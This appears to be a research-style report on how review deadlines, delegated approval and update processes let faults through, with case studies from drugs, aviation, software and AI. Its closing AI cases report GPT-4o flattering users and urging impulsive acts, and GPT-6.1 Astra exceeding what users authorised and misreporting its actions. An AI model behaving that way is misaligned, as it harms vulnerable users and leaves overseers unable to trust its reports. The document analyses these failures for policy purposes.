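Patent offices are a useful comparison because they allow each examiner a set number of hours per application. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners at the American office through a series of promotions, each of which reduced their hours per application. They found that examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them as their time shrank, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality.

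Comparing each examiner's work before and after a promotion removes much of the problem of some cases being harder than others. Promoted examiners also have more experience and may need less time, but that alone would not explain why the extra patents were worse.

The study is more about workload than deadlines. A regulator with too few staff can give each product too little attention even when the deadline is long. If three AI developers each submit a model in the same week to a team that can properly test one model a month, each model gets the equivalent of ten days of testing, whatever the official deadline is.

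### What earlier approval is worth

Deadlines may do more good than harm even if they let more faults through, because patients can also die waiting for a drug. If a deadline brought forward the approval of ten drugs by two months, and each drug prevented 600 deaths a year, earlier approval would save 1,000 lives. The deadline would be worthwhile unless hurried decisions about those drugs caused more than 1,000 deaths before somebody corrected the mistakes.

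Neither research team claims to have settled this question. Cohen and colleagues note that if regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried review might bring them closer to the right standard, though it would be strange to relax the standard only in December. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that he and his colleagues were "not arguing that these deadlines should be abandoned", but that other methods might balance speed and rigour better.

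Hiring more staff may be one way to speed up approvals. The 1992 law added reviewers and deadlines at the same time, and some of the faster approvals probably came from having more reviewers. An AI regulator could also use developers' fees to hire reviewers, without making the money depend on meeting a target.

### A 30-day limit for AI

The FDA must approve or refuse a drug by its deadline, and the drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. By contrast, under the US executive order of June 2026, a developer may release its model after 30 days even if the testers have not finished or are not satisfied.

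A reviewer who has to decide by a deadline is tempted to approve despite having doubts. If the release can instead go ahead without approval once the deadline passes, the reviewer no longer faces that temptation, but the product reaches users with the doubts unresolved. The drug studies measured the effects of hurried approvals, so they can't be used to estimate how many faults would get through because a review was unfinished.

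Suppose testers discover on day 24 that certain wording gets a new model to help plan a cyberattack, and the developer needs eight days to fix the fault. A regulator with the FDA's powers could refuse approval and test the fix. Under the 30-day arrangement, the developer could release the model on day 31 with the fault unfixed, or on day 33 with a fix that nobody outside the company had checked.

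An FDA reviewer has ten months to assess existing evidence from human trials that typically last five to ten years. AI testers may also have to design and run the tests, as well as interpret the results, within 30 days. But software tests can be much quicker than clinical trials, so the gap between ten months and 30 days is not a fair measure of how much less careful the AI review would be. That depends on how quickly the testers find faults, as in the earlier calculation of review length.

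The findings about people are more likely to apply to AI testing. If AI testers behave like drug reviewers, the last tasks will suffer most, such as consulting outside experts, writing warnings for users and retesting repairs. Testers could protect this work by telling the developer about serious faults as they find them and keeping the last week for retesting. The time limit should count working days, since a 30-day review that starts on 10 December would lose much of its time to holidays. An agency that wants careful reviews shouldn't advertise how many models it has cleared. It could instead publish how many planned tests it failed to finish.

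When a chatbot runs on the developer's servers, the developer can undo an update within minutes, whereas patients may have been taking a drug for years by the time it gets a black-box warning. Testers can therefore keep working after a chatbot update is released, and a fault they find on day 45 is still worth finding. This makes a short review before release easier to defend, unless rollback is impossible or a single misuse could cause a disaster.

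The holding tank would suit AI updates well. If the 30 days ended with important tests unfinished, the developer could begin a staged rollout and widen it only once the tests were done. That would give the developer some early customers and experience of real use. Even a small release may be too risky for models that could cause a disaster, so the testers would need the power to extend the review. They should have to give a specific reason and a new date for each extension. Otherwise developers could face the open-ended waits that led Congress to set deadlines for the FDA.

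## Records and surveys of updates in use

### Change plans for medical AI

American developers of medical AI have been able to ask for a pre-authorised change plan since December 2022. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

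Most other counts are consistent with this. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted 15 AI devices with a plan by the end of 2024. Innolitics, a consultancy that works with device makers, counted another 30 for 2025 in its *2025 Year in Review*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) gives a much higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices. The teams may have identified plans differently, but even by that count, five in six devices had none. Use doesn't seem to have risen sharply since then, as Innolitics' *March 2026* (2026) found plans for two of that month's 24 AI software clearances.

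The work of preparing a plan may deter developers. Carvalho points out that a plan needs regulatory, clinical and technical expertise, much of which the developer has to pay for before it knows whether the plan will save any money. Small firms would find this hardest. But Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had managed to get plans, and they concluded that the barriers had not yet been identified. Developers may also see no need for a plan, because they can often decide for themselves that a change is too small to require a submission. The low count of plans therefore doesn't show that developers rarely update their devices.

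Existing plans can be broad. Carvalho describes one for Clarius OB AI, which measures a fetus in ultrasound images. The plan lets the developer change the model's architecture, its training methods and the processing of its results, and adapt the model to newer versions of the company's scanner. The plan for SleepStageML, which identifies sleep stages from brain signals, also covers retraining, new architectures and the thresholds for rejecting a poor signal. Under either plan, the developer could replace most of the model without asking the FDA again.

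Hospitals can't always find out how the developer has to test such changes. Eglovitch reports that 83% of the plans studied by Dabek and colleagues disclosed how the developer would make and test changes, and 74% disclosed how it would tell users about them. The FDA sees more than the public does, so the missing details are probably in the plans themselves but left out of the public summaries. Among the plans that explained how users would hear of an update, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, which a busy radiologist could easily miss, and only 30% included writing to users directly.

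These records also cover only part of medical AI. According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. The plans it had approved by then were therefore for updates that a developer prepares and releases. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, and none of them appears to use generative AI.

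### One update made under a plan

IMVARIA used its change plan to update Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that extra information is missing, the system uses version 1.

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a team that includes IMVARIA staff ran both versions of the system on the same 300 patients. Version 1 identified 34 of the 83 patients who had the disease, and version 2 identified 37. Of the 217 who did not have it, version 1 correctly cleared 188 and version 2 cleared 191. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan required only non-inferiority,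 with a margin of ten percentage points. The uncertainty range for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1.

The margin was generous. Version 1 had a sensitivity of 41%, so an update that found almost a quarter fewer of the sick patients could have passed with enough test data. The update also had to meet the original device's minimum of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which at least set a fixed floor for the series.

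IMVARIA tested version 2 on the same 300 patients it had used to get authorisation for version 1. Reusing them makes the comparison between versions more precise, and doing so once probably does little harm. If IMVARIA used these patients for every future version, it would face the problem that Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated, in which a developer gradually learns what scores well on one set of data.

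### Recalls of AI devices

About one AI medical device in 20 has been recalled in the US. Estimates range from 4.8% of 903 devices (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*) to 6.3% of 950 (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*).

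Some of these recalls have nothing to do with AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives low battery life and a faulty lock as examples, though software caused 75% of the 113 recalls in its sample. Ren and colleagues found that 12% of products combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2% of software-only products.

Manufacturers blame very few recalls on updates. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 162 recalls by recorded cause and counted 68 under software design and seven under software changes. They write that software changes contribute substantially to AI recalls, which is hard to justify from a share of 4%. Lee and colleagues had a separate category for changes made after clearance, and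 at most two of their 182 recalls could belong to it.

The true number could be much higher. Manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the recalls that Chen and colleagues studied, and a company that finds a bug in its latest version may record it as a design fault even if an update introduced it. A developer can also fix a bad update with another update without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues had to leave out such fixes, which are probably common in software.

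The timing of recalls suggests that many faults were present from the start. In Lee and colleagues' data, 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for comparable devices of all kinds. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (range 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues also found more recalls among devices without a clinical study (7.8%, compared with 2.6%), but the link was much weaker after they adjusted for other differences. Devices with missing information about such a study then had 1.4 times the recall risk of devices with one, and the range of 0.8 to 3.5 includes no effect.

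Lee and colleagues also found that companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and they suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster. But listed companies may sell more units of each device, which would give customers more chances to notice a fault, and they may have larger departments for reporting faults. The analysis adjusted for validation, medical specialty and year of clearance, but not for sales. A recall also depends on somebody finding the fault and admitting it, so a company may have no recalls because it is careful or because it isn't looking for faults.

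Recall records can't yet show whether change plans make devices safer. If one in 20 devices were recalled, the 43 devices with plans would have about two recalls, far too few to compare with devices without plans.

### Recalls repaired over the air

Vehicle records include the share of recalled products that have been repaired, a figure that medical records mostly lack. Carmakers report it to NHTSA every quarter. It is often low for traditional recalls, because owners have to take the car to a workshop. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that completion had averaged about 65% in the preceding decade.

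Over-the-air repairs can reach much higher completion rates. In October 2021 Tesla released a test version of its driving software that could make cars brake for no reason. Tesla sent a corrected version within days, and in less than a week, by 29 October, more than 99.8% of the affected cars had installed it (all but 17 of 11,704), according to the company's recall report. The owners had volunteered to try new software, so they were probably quicker than most to accept an update. Cars that are parked out of range or whose owners ignore the prompt will take longer.

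A completion rate counts only installations, though, so a carmaker could reach 100% with an update that doesn't work. This matters more for driving software than for a part such as an airbag, because an engineer can test a new airbag on its own, while an update meant to keep drivers attentive has to change how people behave.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021 after Teslas hit stopped emergency vehicles. The agency concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused it.

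In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the US, although it disagreed with the US road safety agency's analysis. The remedy was an over-the-air update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and could suspend drivers from using the steering feature if they repeatedly failed those checks. The investigation had taken more than two years, but Tesla began sending out the update almost immediately.

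In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's recall remedy was adequate. It cited crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problem but were not part of the recall. In a letter to Tesla that May, NHTSA said it knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the remedy.

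A fleet of two million cars would still have crashes even if the update had halved the risk, so those 20 crashes don't prove that it failed. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on before and after the update. Tesla has the mileage data, and the agency asked for detailed information. Tesla's later updates make the comparison harder, because any improvement could be due to them rather than the recall. NHTSA had still not announced a conclusion in late 2025, more than 18 months after opening the inquiry.

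A regulator could avoid some of this delay by agreeing on the measure of success before the remedy goes out. If Tesla had sent the update to a random half of the cars for the first month, comparing drivers' attention between the two halves would have given fairly strong evidence of whether the update worked. A staged rollout leaves some cars waiting anyway, so choosing them at random would have little downside, though NHTSA might reasonably object to leaving a million cars without a safety repair.

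### Measuring a chatbot before and after an update

Developers don't file recalls for chatbots, so outsiders who suspect that a model has changed have to test it themselves. The best-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers seemed to fall from 98% to 2%, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

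Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that these tests measured changes in behaviour, not loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would score far lower without having become worse at arithmetic. The newer version's programs had failed largely because it added formatting marks around its code, which the test did not remove. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later used a balanced set of prime and non-prime numbers and found a smaller fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%.

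The criticism was fair, but GPT-4's behaviour had changed. Software that a business used to feed the code GPT-4 wrote straight into another program would have stopped working in June, even if the code was as good as ever. An update can therefore harm a local operator without making the model less capable.

Later studies have concentrated on detecting whether a model has changed at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2025), compare two sets of answers to the same prompts and calculate whether one model could plausibly have produced both. They tested 31 services that sold access to Meta's Llama models against the original models, which they could run themselves because Meta publishes the weights. Answers from 11 of the services differed detectably from the originals, so customers who chose a model by name did not always get the same model. Companies sometimes compress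 a model to make it cheaper to run, which could explain the differences. The different answers were not necessarily worse.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that is cheap enough to run continuously. It uses the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, which only some developers make available. The method repeatedly requests a single word and checks whether the average probabilities have shifted. It can detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A hospital could use it to learn that a model has changed, but would still need its own tests to find out whether the change is dangerous.

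The service can change even if the weights don't. In an explanation published in September 2025, Anthropic attributed weeks of complaints about Claude's answers to three faults in the systems that run its models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting.

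In this case the users were right that the chatbot had become worse, and the developer's tests had missed the problem. But people often make the same complaint when nothing has changed, perhaps because they have started to give the chatbot harder tasks or have noticed more of its mistakes.

### Pinned versions and their retirement

Customers who build a product on a developer's model can often avoid surprise updates through *version pinning*, which means requesting a particular dated version instead of the latest one. OpenAI, for example, lets businesses keep using a dated version until it retires that version. If they request a general model name instead, they may be switched to a new version automatically.

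Pinning lets a local operator refuse an update, but only for a time. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, lets customers move to a new version when it becomes the default, move only when the old version expires, or never move automatically. If a customer chooses the last option and forgets to switch, its product stops working on the retirement date.

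The 60-day notice period may be too short for a careful test. Mass General Brigham's silent test of the Epic sepsis model took about six months. A hospital that wanted to test a new language model the same way would have to switch before the test was complete or stop using the system until it was done. A developer could make pinning much more useful to hospitals by giving them six months or a year of notice, although it would then have to keep old models running for a small number of customers.

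Keeping an old version also has risks. If someone discovers a way around the model's safeguards, the customer may stay exposed until it moves to a repaired version. Pinning a version may also not prevent every change in the answers. The faults Anthropic described were in its servers, so a customer that had pinned Claude Sonnet 4 could still have received worse answers. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists, but customers can't return to a preserved model unless the company makes it available again.

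### Approval boards in ordinary software

Many companies require a manager or board outside the team to approve each change to their software. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group now part of Google, has surveyed people who work in software about such practices since 2014. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim drew on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. They found that teams needing outside approval released changes less often, took longer to deliver them and recovered more slowly from failures, and that their changes failed just as often as other teams'.

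Teams did better if colleagues reviewed one another's changes or if they had no approval process. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes was not linked to performance. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failures, and organisations that used it were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers.

A plausible explanation is that a board that meets once a week sees a short description of each change and knows too little to find a subtle bug. This fits Aghion and Tirole's point that an overloaded superior tends to approve whatever she receives. Waiting for the board also encourages teams to bundle many changes into one large release, which makes a fault harder to trace.

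But the surveys measured practices and results at the same time, so they can't show which came first or whether the boards caused the delays. A company with old, fragile software may introduce a board because its changes keep failing. If the board then brought failures down to the average, a survey would find no difference between companies with and without boards, even though the board had worked.

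The sample is also a problem because DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and referrals, so nobody knows what share of the people who saw the invitation responded. People who follow DORA are likely to know that it favours fast releases and light approval. Respondents also estimated their own teams' failure rates, and someone who dislikes the approval board may remember its delays better than the bugs it caught.

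The biggest limitation of the DORA surveys for AI is the type of failure they cover. DORA asked about changes that damaged a service or needed a quick repair, which teams usually notice within hours. A board that prevented one disaster in every 1,000 releases could be well worth having, but its effect wouldn't show up in an average failure rate. The surveys are a reasonable argument against sending every small update to a committee, though they provide little evidence about an outside check on a model that might help somebody make a weapon.

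### Pressure on Boeing's reviewers and the FAA's staff

Aviation offers evidence about delegated review because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees check their own company's aircraft on its behalf. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The congressional investigation of the 737 MAX made the results public.

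The FAA questioned 32 of Boeing's delegated reviewers in 2021, and about 35% described pressure or obstacles to speaking openly with the agency. The similarity to the 2016 figure is suggestive, but the sample is small. Even if the FAA had chosen the 32 at random from the unit, the true share could be from about 20% to 50%.

Staff at the regulator felt pressure too. The research organisation MITRE surveyed FAA safety staff after the two 737 MAX crashes, and 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed that outside influence was affecting safety decisions. The crashes may have raised this figure by making staff more aware of industry influence. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to respond.

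None of the surveys shows how often pressure changed a decision. An engineer might feel pressure and still refuse to sign, or might approve a bad design without noticing any pressure. The surveys also don't compare delegated reviewers with government inspectors doing the same work, so they can't show that delegation itself was the cause. The Gujarat audit experiment gives much stronger evidence about cause.

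The surveys are more useful for finding where the pressure comes from. An expert panel that the FAA appointed under a 2020 law interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking that decides who is laid off first. An AI company that sets up an internal safety team, as the White House accord requires, could take decisions about the team's pay and layoffs away from the managers whose products it checks.

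### Shortened testing at OpenAI

Similar complaints have come from people who test AI models. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a model OpenAI was about to release.

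The report also cited former staff who said that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model rather than the one it released. Critics said the company had made only limited use of fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further to find out how dangerous it could become if misused.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. It said that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it released, and that there was no agreed method for the fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

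Both accounts could be true. An automated test may do in an hour what once took a person a week, so less time doesn't always mean less testing. But automation helps mainly with known dangers. If testers took two months to find some of GPT-4's capabilities because nobody knew to look for them, a faster version of the old tests might not have found them sooner.

Some later evidence supports the testers. When OpenAI released o3 a few days later, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, disclosed that it had received access about three weeks before the release. This was longer than the shortest period in the newspaper's account, but much less than six months. METR said it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and expected that more work could have drawn better performance from the model. In the same week, OpenAI released another model, GPT-4.1, without the safety report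 that usually accompanies its major releases, saying it was not a frontier model.

Similar complaints had surfaced in July 2024, when The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

These accounts are good evidence that testers felt rushed at OpenAI, because people with different roles said so over more than one release. They don't establish that the shorter tests missed a dangerous fault, or that rivals' launches caused the hurry. Unhappy staff are more likely to talk to a journalist, and a company under criticism has an incentive to describe its tests as thorough. Developers could settle much of the argument by publishing the date testers received the final version of each release.

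## Case reports of updates released with faulty checks, and of one withheld

Surveys and complaints show that reviewers feel rushed, but to see how a fault gets past them, it helps to follow single changes from start to finish. In the first five cases below, a developer or operator made a change that a better check would probably have stopped. In the sixth, OpenAI tested a new version of a model, disliked the results and held it back.

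### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by having the model write answers, scoring them, and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In April 2025 it prepared an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, that added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together they seem to have weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept the model from flattering people.

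OpenAI alone approved the update. The new version did well on most of the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them), and the company had not asked its testers to look for it. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

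The user trial was a weaker check than it looked because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as part of both training and judging the model. A model that had learned to flatter users would therefore tend to pass. OpenAI overruled the expert testers, who were a more independent check.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for somebody in a mental-health crisis. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed the problem and reduced it quickly by changing the model's standing instructions. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

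OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the user trial looks good, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI itself still weighs the testers' doubts against the ratings. Its account does not mention a deadline or competitors, so the case is better evidence of testing the wrong thing than of rushing.

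### Grok's instructions, May 2025

A chatbot's behaviour can also change without retraining. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people on the social network X and follows standing instructions that xAI writes. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed those instructions to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, that the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process.

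Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorized change, which it had investigated and reversed by the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that the company did not disclose what happened to the staff involved. Nobody outside xAI has confirmed its account.

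This was the second time in three months that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change, the first being after an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). If one employee can install new instructions for every user, the review works only if employees choose to follow it. A stronger system would block the change until a second person had approved it.

After the May incident, xAI promised more checks to stop employees from changing Grok's instructions without review. It also began publishing the instructions and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Outsiders can now notice a change if the published text matches the text in use, but publication doesn't guarantee that anybody will notice before the public does.

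The new measures did not prevent a worse failure in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler. In its apology, xAI attributed this to a code update that was live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. The company did not blame a rogue employee this time, and its process could still let a bad update through even though it had secured the instructions against tampering.

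Neither Grok incident required new weights or greater capability. Most of the developers' written frameworks focus on gains in capability, so they would probably not have called for a new assessment in either case.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the whole computer. The company sent customers two kinds of update. It released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could delay them. It also sent small content files, often several a day, that specified which suspicious behaviour the program should look for. These went to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to stay on an older version of the program.

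At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a content file that told its program to examine 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. In its root-cause analysis of August 2024, CrowdStrike explained that the mismatch had existed since February, but earlier files had never made the program read the 21st item.

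An automated checker approved the file because the checker also assumed there would be 21 items. CrowdStrike's engineers had reason to trust the file because they had stress-tested this type of file in March and several earlier ones had caused no trouble. But none of those had used the 21st item, so their success was not evidence that a file using it would work.

A staged rollout would almost certainly have revealed the fault early, because the crash was immediate and hard to miss. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those, about 85,000 would have crashed. The 8.5 million were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many that ran airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

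CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could no longer start properly, so they could not reliably download the correction. Although CrowdStrike had installed the update remotely, staff had to go to the machines, restart them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Encrypted machines often required a recovery key as well. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the affected customers' Windows sensors to come back online.

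The company added the missing checks and now releases content files in stages. Customers can also choose when to accept new files and on which of their machines. A hospital can update a few office computers first and keep those in its operating theatres on the previous file for a while. Waiting carries a risk, since a new file may contain the defence against an attack that has already started. But a fault that crashes a computer on loading shows up within minutes, so even a short delay would protect well against this kind of failure.

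### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the best-documented failure of delegated review. The FAA lets Boeing's reviewers decide whether much of a design meets its rules, because the agency does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. An FAA office supervises the reviewers' unit and chooses which decisions to make itself. For the MAX, that office had about 45 people and the Boeing unit about 1,500.

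MCAS, the flight-control software that failed, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing added it because larger engines made the MAX handle differently from older 737s when the nose was high. In the original design, MCAS activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It required both a steep angle to the airflow and a strong g-force, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

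Test flights in early 2016 showed a similar handling problem at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover it, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the requirement for a strong g-force. A single faulty angle sensor could now set the system off. MCAS could also start again each time the pilots corrected it, so the total movement could go well beyond 2.5 degrees.

Boeing made this change before it delivered the first MAX in May 2017, so it was a late design change rather than an update to aircraft in service. But the reviewers had formed their view of the system before it changed, which is a familiar problem with updates too.

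Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the enlarged MCAS. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training said they did not know about it. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that Boeing did not update its certification documents to reflect the change. The FAA at first kept the MCAS-related safety assessments for its own engineers and later delegated them to Boeing's unit.

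Within hours of approving the redesign internally in March 2016, Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report. The FAA officials who agreed thought MCAS worked only at high speed. In a later settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

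Commercial pressure is easier to document here than in the other cases. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor addition to an existing system. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting it that way to avoid extra certification and training work, and one of the employees who acted for the FAA agreed. Surveys of Boeing's delegated reviewers also recorded pressure, though a reviewer could accept a convenient description of a system without any threat from a manager.

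Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. Between the crashes, Boeing worked on a repair while the aircraft kept flying. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond if the tail moved by itself. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

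After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX, and the FAA took 20 months to approve its return. The repaired MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose goes too high, and pilots can always overpower it. This time the FAA kept the approval for itself. In June 2019, FAA pilots using a simulator found that a failing computer chip could also move the tail, a fault that a quicker review might have missed. Boeing then redesigned how the plane's two flight computers worked together.

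The MAX had no earlier version of its software to return to, so grounding the fleet was the nearest thing to a rollback. Grounding cost Boeing and the airlines an enormous amount of money, but it removed the hazard, which made 20 months of review defensible on safety grounds. The more serious error was letting the aircraft fly for more than four months after the first crash with only a written warning.

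Congress changed the delegation system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people a large manufacturer appoints to its unit, and manufacturers must tell the agency about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. AI developers could face a similar duty to report any late change that widens what a model may do without a person's approval. If Boeing had been required to file a single clear notice that MCAS could now move the tail four times as far, based on a reading from one sensor, FAA engineers would have had a much better chance of objecting.

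### The Hitomi satellite

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016. Eleven days later the satellite extended a long arm that held some of its instruments. This changed its weight distribution, so the thrusters needed new settings. The ground team prepared the settings partly by hand, made a mistake, and sent the faulty settings to the satellite.

JAXA's own team controlled the Hitomi satellite and needed no one else's permission to change its settings. JAXA's investigation found that the team had not properly verified the new thruster settings, which it could have done with a simulator. Nothing seemed wrong at first because Hitomi normally steered with spinning wheels and needed those settings only in an emergency.

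On 26 March, Hitomi's control system wrongly calculated that the satellite was turning and used the wheels to counter the rotation, which set the satellite spinning. The satellite then went into safe mode and fired its thrusters to stop the spin. Because the thruster settings were wrong, this made it spin faster until both solar panels and other parts broke off. JAXA stopped trying to recover the satellite a month later.

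Nobody could reach Hitomi to intervene by hand, and the ground team was not in constant contact with it. The satellite had a safe mode as a local safeguard, but the update had broken it. A fault in an emergency setting can stay hidden as long as nothing else goes wrong. Anyone who relies on rollback or a shutdown procedure for an AI system should therefore test that procedure again after each update, including updates that seem unrelated to it.

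JAXA later clarified which checks its staff and contractors were responsible for, and separated the roles of project manager and lead scientist. It launched a replacement, XRISM, in September 2023.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026. The model would have replaced GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks before, and could do longer tasks with less human help. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

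GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The original Wall Street Journal report did not name them. Without the names or scores, outsiders can't tell how far short GPT-6.1 fell.

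Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, but the news reports attribute it only to the company and mention no regulator or outside auditor who required it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the result. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, and a persistent model is also more likely to push past a limit. A score for completed tasks could therefore have improved while the model became less safe.

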